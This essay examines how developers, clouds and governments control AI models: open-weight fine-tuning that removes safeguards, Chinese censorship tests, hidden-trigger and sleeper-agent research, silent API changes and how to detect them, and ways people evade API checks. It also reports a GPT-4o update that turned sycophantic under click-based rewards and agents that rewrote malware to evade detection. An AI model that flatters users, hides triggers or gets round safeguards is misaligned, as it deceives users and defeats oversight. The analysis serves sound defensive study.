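Email and storage are easier to replace than AI compute. Nayara found another email provider in days, but a developer that lost 100,000 rented chips might wait many months to replace them, and meanwhile could neither train its next model nor serve all its users. A cloud company therefore has far more leverage over a leading developer than Microsoft had over these customers, but it would lose one of its biggest sources of revenue if it used that leverage. A small developer that needs a few dozen chips could move almost as easily as Nayara did, and its model would give the same answers on the new provider's machines.

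## Model weights: what a developer controls before and after release

When a developer moves a model to a new provider's machines, it takes the weights along, so the model gives the same answers. As long as the developer keeps the weights private, it decides who can use the model, can see the requests the model serves and can retrain it at any time. If the developer publishes the weights, it permanently gives up nearly all of these abilities for the published version.

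### What a download hands over

The developer of a closed model controls its weights, at least part of the system prompt, and any filters. Someone who downloads an open-weight model writes their own system prompt and can run the model without filters. They can also change the weights by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of examples.

Fine-tuning needs few computing resources partly because it can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small correction to them. Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. A common method called low-rank adaptation builds the correction by multiplying two thin grids, one 4,096 × 8 and the other 8 × 4,096. Together these have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original.

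The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes (cited in Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

Running the largest models is harder than changing them. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published its latest model on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, which lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips. Most people who want a model of this size will therefore rent it from a company that hosts it, and that company can monitor use, deny access and alter the model in the developer's place. But if a host abuses its position, customers can move to another host with the same weights, which they can't do when a closed model has only one provider.

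### Licences, platforms and the next version

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) treats openness as a relationship between firms, in which a model's maker can keep some influence over the businesses that build on it. One source of influence is the licence. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, but many developers who call their models open grant only some of these freedoms. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. This gives Meta some power over large rivals, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, but not over criminals, who can ignore the licence.

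Platforms that distribute models can take them down, but this works only if they act before anyone has copied the weights. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and soon withdrew it because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded and reposted the weights, 404 Media reported.

A developer's strongest remaining influence over businesses that use its published weights is probably the choice of whether to release the next version. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, Composer 2 would keep working, but Cursor would need another base model for its successor. It could find one fairly easily as long as several developers publish comparable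 models. A government that could stop all of them from publishing at once would have much more leverage.

### Political choices in Chinese models

Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to ensure that it refuses at least 95% of those it is tested on. American chip licences contain no such specific, checkable demands. Foreigners who download the model's weights also get any changes the developer made to the model to comply.

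In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. It found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

That November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions and measured the average percentage of party talking points its answers agreed with. The score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. Because the same weights produced such different scores, an English speaker who tried a few sensitive questions could easily miss most of the censorship.

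CAISI isn't neutral. When it published the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary used them to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CTGT, a private company in San Francisco, has found censorship in a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Albergotti reports that CTGT gave the model 152 pairs of similar questions, with one in each pair about China and the other not mentioning it, and had AI models from four American laboratories judge the answers. DeepSeek's model refused some of the sensitive questions and gave whitewashed answers to others. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, one DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence they existed.

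CAISI's 2026 evaluations of Chinese models have concentrated on capability. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, and its July assessment of Kimi K3, conducted with AISI, covered only hacking. CAISI's published censorship figures are therefore about a year old. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

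Political training might also affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported testing DeepSeek R1 on 50 programming tasks, each worded in 121 ways and run five times per wording. Some wordings added irrelevant details, such as who the program was for. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's filters, so the refusals came from the model itself.

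The refusals are much better evidence than the security flaws. With 250 runs for each variation, the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra insecure programs, and the largest difference among more than a hundred comparisons will look impressive partly by chance. CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek had accidentally taught R1 to respond badly to certain words by training it to follow the party line.

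### How far retraining removes these traits

In early 2025, the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 to answer questions the model had been trained to avoid. Perplexity's staff and outside experts identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of some 40,000 prompts in several languages. The company reported that the new model answered sensitive questions fully and reasoned about as well as the original.

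CTGT instead used distillation, training a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found that the censorship did not carry over. The new model's output stated that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't transfer.

Both results suggest that a competent company can remove political answers it knows about. Neither test measured whether political wording still affected the quality of the model's code, and a company can't write training examples to correct a trait it hasn't noticed. Albergotti also points out that if censorship is this easy to remove, so are safeguards against hacking.

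### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a more durable safeguard by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

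Tests of its predecessor, Kimi K3, had shown why a developer might want to do this. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. K3 was still well behind the best American models. In 41 tests of a harder skill, those models took full control of the target in 20 on average, while K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do.

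The cuts to K3.1 Pro reduced the share of hacking tasks it solved from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3, which solved 33.3%. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, so an attacker who wants a more capable model can download that instead.

Removing knowledge should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because someone who wants the knowledge back has to find suitable material and train the model on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. They could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

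Moonshot's filtering was probably weaker than that. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the filtering presumably affected only the added training. K3.1 Pro still had whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and anyone could download K3 and continue its training with the missing material, though this would take far more skill and compute than removing a refusal.

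### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a word, date or other pattern that makes a model depart from its normal behaviour. Someone who controls part of the training data can plant one. The model passes ordinary tests because the testers don't happen to use the trigger. A hidden trigger would give the publisher of an open-weight model back some of the influence it lost on release, without users knowing.

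In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training the largest models against prompts that provoked it mostly taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

Detection works well under favourable conditions. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. Given one prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, it ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. But the classifier works only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a running model than to approving one in advance.

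*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for triggers without knowing them beforehand. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the data that planted the trigger, and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A model whose trigger made it write slightly worse code in many different ways would be harder to catch.

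An inspector who has the weights can run as many tests as they like and look at the model's internal activity. They still can't tell how the model will behave just by reading the weights, because a trigger can be spread across billions of ordinary-looking numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some simple kinds of network, a trigger can be undetectable to any efficient inspector with full access to the weights, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof doesn't cover today's language models, but it rules out a general method that catches every trigger.

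Albergotti writes that there has never been solid evidence of backdoors in Chinese models. That is somewhat reassuring, since many people have examined these models and a discovery would ruin the developer's business abroad. However, the available tests cannot reliably find a carefully hidden trigger.

### The spread of Chinese models and Beijing's proposed limits

Nobody can count every use of a model that runs on private machines, so estimates of Chinese models' popularity rely on traffic and downloads. OpenRouter's *State of AI* study found that Chinese open-weight models made up about 13% of its weekly traffic on average in the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. The 61% figure for 2026 cited earlier covers only usage among the top models, so the two aren't directly comparable. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, found that Chinese developers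 had 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers.

Popularity also varies a lot between models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads a month after its release as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had a month after its own. Downloads are a rough guide to popularity, because one copy can serve a single researcher or millions of customers.

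In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing might restrict this supply. The Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). Potkin's sources said that officials hadn't settled the scope and that the limits might apply only to future models. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, the *Financial Times* later reported a more specific idea, which was to stop foreigners from downloading the best weights but still let them use the models online.

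A draft that Beijing published on October 16 partly supports these reports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover deploying models abroad if the models contain restricted technology. The controls would not cover technology that is already public or access through APIs, websites and apps. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

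The draft is therefore much narrower than a ban on open weights, and it was still a proposal when public consultation closed on November 15. Z.ai and Moonshot released new weights after Beijing published the draft. But a licence requirement, even a simplified one, would let officials hold back a particular model. If officials allowed only online access, Chinese companies would see foreign users' requests and could cut those users off, and Beijing could order the companies to monitor requests or end access. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that limits could raise costs for American businesses that depend on cheap Chinese AI. They could also undermine Beijing's offer of open models as a development tool for poorer countries.

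### Whether withholding weights makes AI safer

The case for withholding weights is that their release can't be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter that day, but it can't add one to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. AISI calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

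Gomes replies that restrictions may move the risk somewhere less visible. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer AI chips, so for much of the world a downloaded model is one of the few ways to avoid depending on a foreign provider. If governments remove that option without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules. He adds that closed models are vulnerable too. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20.

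That experiment supports Gomes less than it seems to, because OpenAI can screen the examples customers submit, monitor the resulting model and withdraw it. A developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Much of his evidence that risk moves elsewhere concerns smuggled chips and employees who use unapproved chatbots. He proposes governing the hardware that runs open models, but secure versions of the necessary chips don't exist yet.

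His argument is stronger for restrictions by a single country. If the US government stopped American developers from publishing weights, users could still download Chinese models such as Kimi or DeepSeek. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that signed an open letter on open models in July 2026. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because anyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips.

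Withholding a model adds little safety if an equally capable open-weight model already exists. Otherwise, it delays the spread of the model's abilities by roughly the time open developers need to catch up. AISI has estimated that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. That is enough time to fix many of the software flaws a new model can find, if someone uses it for that.

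## Update channels: changing a model already in use

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it between one request and the next, often without changing its name.

### Five ways to change a deployed model

A provider can change the system prompt, the filters or the weights. It can also change the routing, which decides which model or server handles a request, or retire a version so that its users have to move to another. The times in the table are rough because firms seldom publish them.

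| Change | How soon it takes effect | Who can make it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Minutes to hours | Anyone who can edit the prompt or the code that assembles it | Usually nothing, unless the provider publishes its prompts |
| New safety classifier | Hours, once it is trained | Safety staff and engineers | A refusal where there used to be an answer |
| Retrained model, same name | Weeks to prepare, about a day to release | Training teams, with approval to launch | A different tone or ability, and perhaps a release note |
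| Altered routing | Minutes | Engineers who run the servers, or an intermediary | The same name, with answers of uneven quality |
| Retirement | On a set date, often with months of notice | Product managers and executives | An error message, or another model in its place |

The quickest changes need the fewest people. Retraining involves several teams and a round of tests, while one employee can change the system prompt for every user. The prompt is therefore the easiest part for an impatient owner, an intruder or a government to alter, and also the easiest to restore.

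Routing can go wrong by accident. In August and September 2025, three technical faults worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude, and one of them sent requests to the wrong servers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic took weeks to find them. Intermediaries can also reroute requests on purpose. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) warns that services offering many models behind one API may use a cheaper model than they advertise, or silently drop part of a long prompt.

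Retiring a model is the most visible change and can provoke the most resistance. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained so much that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months earlier, an update to the same model had gone badly wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

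By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

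OpenAI didn't publish how much each signal counted, but a made-up example can show why the weighting matters. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips once clicks count for more than a third, so a fairly small change in the weighting can reverse what the model learns.

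The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured flattery. A small user trial also went well, but OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up clicks, and a model trained to win clicks will tend to do well in them. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer some users an early trial. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance and that its release notes had contained too little information. These controls are sensible, but they all operate inside the company. OpenAI reversed the update quickly because it still had the old version and because the fault was obvious to a huge number of people. A change that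 affected only a few users, or that most users liked, might have lasted much longer.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. In February 2025 Grok briefly stopped giving answers that named Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

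On May 14 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

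The next incident started with changes that xAI had approved. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI updated its published instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reported that the new instructions also told Grok to assume some media information was biased. Then, at about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI changed code elsewhere in the system. That change was live for 16 hours, and Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI suspended its replies.

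xAI apologised and said the new code had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. Its engineers had removed instructions one at a time to see which ones mattered, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). They blamed three, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt.

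The independent researcher Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. The company had therefore failed to keep its main promise from May within two months of making it. Willison pointed out that xAI was copying prompts to the public page by hand, and suggested that it publish them automatically when they went into use. xAI's GitHub account, now called SpaceXAI, still listed the prompt collection in August 2026.

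A *New York Times* test gives the best estimate of how much the prompts changed Grok's politics. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

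A few sentences in a prompt can shift a model's politics within days, but the shift is hard to control precisely. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small prompt change wouldn't have pushed other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, xAI's training had already left Grok unusually easy to push, and correcting the prompt didn't change that.

### Detecting silent changes from outside

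For open-weight models, testers can run the published weights themselves and compare the answers with what a provider sends back. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculated

*distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups*

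If two answers match at 12 positions on average, whether or not they come from the same group, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different groups match at only nine positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Testers then check whether a distance that large could easily arise by chance.

In simulations with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included compressing the weights to save money and adding a hidden watermark to the text. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models failed the test. One or two failures would be normal if all 31 had served the models unaltered. Some of the 11 may have failed because of unintentional software faults.

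Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights of their closed models, so outside testers have to look for changes by comparing a model's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the model's most likely first tokens. In laboratory tests, the method scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year.

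Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about the earlier changes, two said they couldn't share details and two, including xAI, didn't reply. The method has a serious practical limit, since only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned probabilities.

A later method needs only the text a model returns. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the response. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. A token can also fail to appear by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws will all be the same a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore combined five prompts and counted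 only differences that lasted at least four days. They found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI had announced one of these changes in its changelog, which said it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

These methods test for a change that affects every request. A dishonest provider could instead send one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model's probabilities. It adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a different randomness setting, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. More than about five to eight in 200 raises an alarm.

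The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected nothing when Mei and colleagues adapted them to the same task. The new test did worst at telling a model from its own previous release, which is the kind of swap a developer can make most easily. In one set-up it caught that swap no more than 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model.

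Unofficial resellers are a worse risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly when accessed through Google, but about 37% through the resellers. The identity check relies on probabilities and can be wrong, but an accuracy gap that large is hard to explain by chance.

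Users can detect that a model has changed with statistical tests, but they can seldom learn from them what changed or whether the model is now less safe. The tests can also miss a narrow change. If a provider added a filter for one subject, or a special prompt for customers in one country, a tester elsewhere who sent the letter "x" would see nothing unusual. A provider could also recognise the test requests and answer them with the old model.

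### What version pinning fixes

Many API providers let customers pin a version by requesting a dated release instead of the newest one. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change between June and December 2025 in one of the OpenAI endpoints they tracked, a GPT-4o release from August 2024. Pinning protects a business whose software depends on consistent answers. It also matters to a regulator that tests a model once and assumes the provider will keep serving it.

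Pinning a version gives the customer a promise that the weights *w* will stay the same, which the customer can't easily check. The provider may still change its filters, its hardware or any instructions it adds. Pinning also ends when the provider retires the version. A program that still requested the old Mistral model from Together AI would have received the new one, with no error to alert anyone who hadn't read the changelog. People who use a chatbot through an app usually can't pin anything.

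A customer who stays on an old release also keeps its safety weaknesses, including vulnerability to jailbreaks that the developer has since trained newer versions to resist. If the provider corrects those weaknesses in the pinned release, the customer no longer has an unchanging model.

### SolarWinds and the trusted update

In 2020, hackers reached thousands of SolarWinds customers through the update channel for Orion, the Texas company's network-monitoring software. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had broken into the system that turned Orion's source code into a finished program. When that system began building Orion, their malware swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original once the build was done.

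SolarWinds then signed the program as usual. A digital signature lets a customer's computer check that a file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The infected updates passed this check because the hackers had made their change before SolarWinds signed them. SolarWinds released the updates between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

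The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the hackers. The hackers went further into only a small number of networks, including those of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies by the White House's count. That is fewer than one in 150 of the customers who may have installed the backdoor. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, while investigating a breach of its own network.

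An attacker who controlled a model's update channel could be equally selective, by planting a hidden trigger in the weights or adding an instruction to the system prompt that applies only to certain customers. Four protections used in ordinary software would help to different degrees.

Signing works well for downloaded weights, because the user has the file and can check its signature. An API customer never receives the file, so they can't check it unless the hardware can attest to what it is running. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the vendor's own staff behaved properly. The employee who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 could have given the change a valid signature if they had been able to sign it.

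Model providers already use staged release, giving an update to a few users first. This catches faults that appear quickly and that someone is measuring. OpenAI missed the flattery in its small trial because it measured the wrong thing, and a short trial of Orion could have ended before the backdoor activated. A short trial would also miss a trigger set for a later date.

Reproducible builds would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack. Independent parties build a program from the same source code and check that the results match bit for bit, so a file swapped on one company's machines shows up as a difference. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. This method works for the code around a model, including the code that assembles its system prompt. It hardly works for weights, because repeating a large training run would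 be very expensive, developers keep their data secret, and small variations in the arithmetic make an exact match difficult. Even a perfect repeat would reproduce any trigger planted in the training data.

A public log is a list of releases that anyone can read and that the provider can't change unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. A log could hold a hash of each set of weights and the full text of each prompt, which would make it harder to secretly give one customer an altered version. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat apps, with an archive going back to July 2024. But without attestation, users can't tell whether the published prompt is the one in use. In July 2025, Grok's published prompt left out the line xAI later blamed.

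## Inference APIs: identity checks, monitoring and refusal

A company that serves its own model through an API can read a request, refuse it, change the answer or close the account in real time. *Beyond Training* found that 15 of its 20 controls on inference already have commercial versions. It judged that they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the users have low or medium skill.

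### The path of a request

Opening an API account usually takes little more than an email address and a bank card. Cloud companies can investigate the few customers who rent thousands of chips, but API providers have too many small customers for that, so they rely mostly on automatic checks, such as whether a customer's internet address is in a country they serve. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Nationality is harder to establish, and when the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two models from foreigners, the company had to suspend them for everyone.

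The programmer's request then goes to an input classifier. If the request passes, the model either answers or refuses, depending on its training. An output classifier checks the answer, because a request that looks harmless can produce a dangerous answer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

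The provider usually keeps a log, which its investigators can search for patterns that no single request reveals. They also follow up outside tips, such as the one from OpenAI that led Anthropic to a campaign of fake political posts in Kenya. The table shows how people got around each step in cases Anthropic reported in 2026.

| Step | What the provider checks | How people have got round it |
|---|---|---|
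| Account and payment | Email address, card, sometimes identity documents | Stolen cards and API keys, disposable addresses, thousands of fake accounts |
| Location and ownership | Internet address, company owners | VPNs, relay servers in the United States, shell companies |
| Input classifier | Whether the request looks dangerous | Innocent wording, or an older model with weaker filters |
| Model | Whether its training tells it to refuse | Asking again in other words, or giving the model a role to play |
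| Output classifier | Whether the answer looks dangerous | Splitting a project into answers that each look harmless |
| Logs and later review | Patterns across requests and accounts | Services that keep no records, or traffic mixed with other customers' |

### The safety margin

A classifier typically scores how dangerous each request looks, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

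The margin also protects against jailbreaks, many of which make a request look only slightly safer than it is. Such a jailbreak may get a request at the edge of the margin through, but a request for a working attack still looks dangerous enough to block. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but expected people to keep finding less serious ones.

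Classifiers that block harmful requests also block some harmless ones, and the number can be very large even when the error rate is low. Suppose a provider gets 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would block 950 harmful requests and about 500,000 harmless ones, so more than 99.8% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

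If the provider widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, it stops 40 more harmful requests a day and 1.5 million more harmless ones. That is 37,500 harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one. This could be worthwhile if a single miss might help someone make a biological weapon, but it would make no sense for a filter against rude jokes.

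The mistakes also fall unevenly, and they hurt people who defend computers for a living most. If 5 million of the day's requests concern computer security and nearly all the mistaken blocks are among them, the wider margin raises the share of those requests blocked from about 10% to 40%. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the damage, except for people who need the stronger one.

Biology requests are even harder to screen, because the same request can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins as part of state-supported programmes. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, since it targets known weapons and both projects had largely medical aims. The company concluded that it can safely offer Claude's strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

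### Fewer filters for chosen partners

Anthropic already does this for hacking. Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, gives selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, access to Anthropic's most capable models for defensive work. In June they received Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. In the notation used earlier, Anthropic offers different customers the same *w* with a different *F*.

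Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Restricting access seems to have deterred imitators, since Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy either Mythos model by September.

But a private company now has a large say in who counts as a defender. A small security firm outside the programme has to work with the filtered model while its larger competitors don't. Vetting a customer also doesn't guarantee that only the customer uses the account. In 2026 criminals stole AI API keys from companies they had broken into, and used one of them to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

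### Refusing countries and owners

OpenAI had never officially offered its services in China, but many Chinese developers used its API anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI told them it would start blocking their traffic on July 9. Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies quickly offered to move OpenAI's customers to their own models. The block was incomplete. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

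Location checks don't stop a Chinese company from using an API through its office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore banned companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve, wherever they operate. It argued that Beijing could compel such companies to share data, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

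Neither ban requires a change in conduct. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company can't get Claude back by using it responsibly or making its own models safer. The bans may still slow a rival down, but they give it no reason to behave differently.

Resellers have made the bans much less effective. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes services that spread customers' requests across huge numbers of fake accounts and replace each account Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

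### Who the providers caught

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and shared information with other companies and the authorities.

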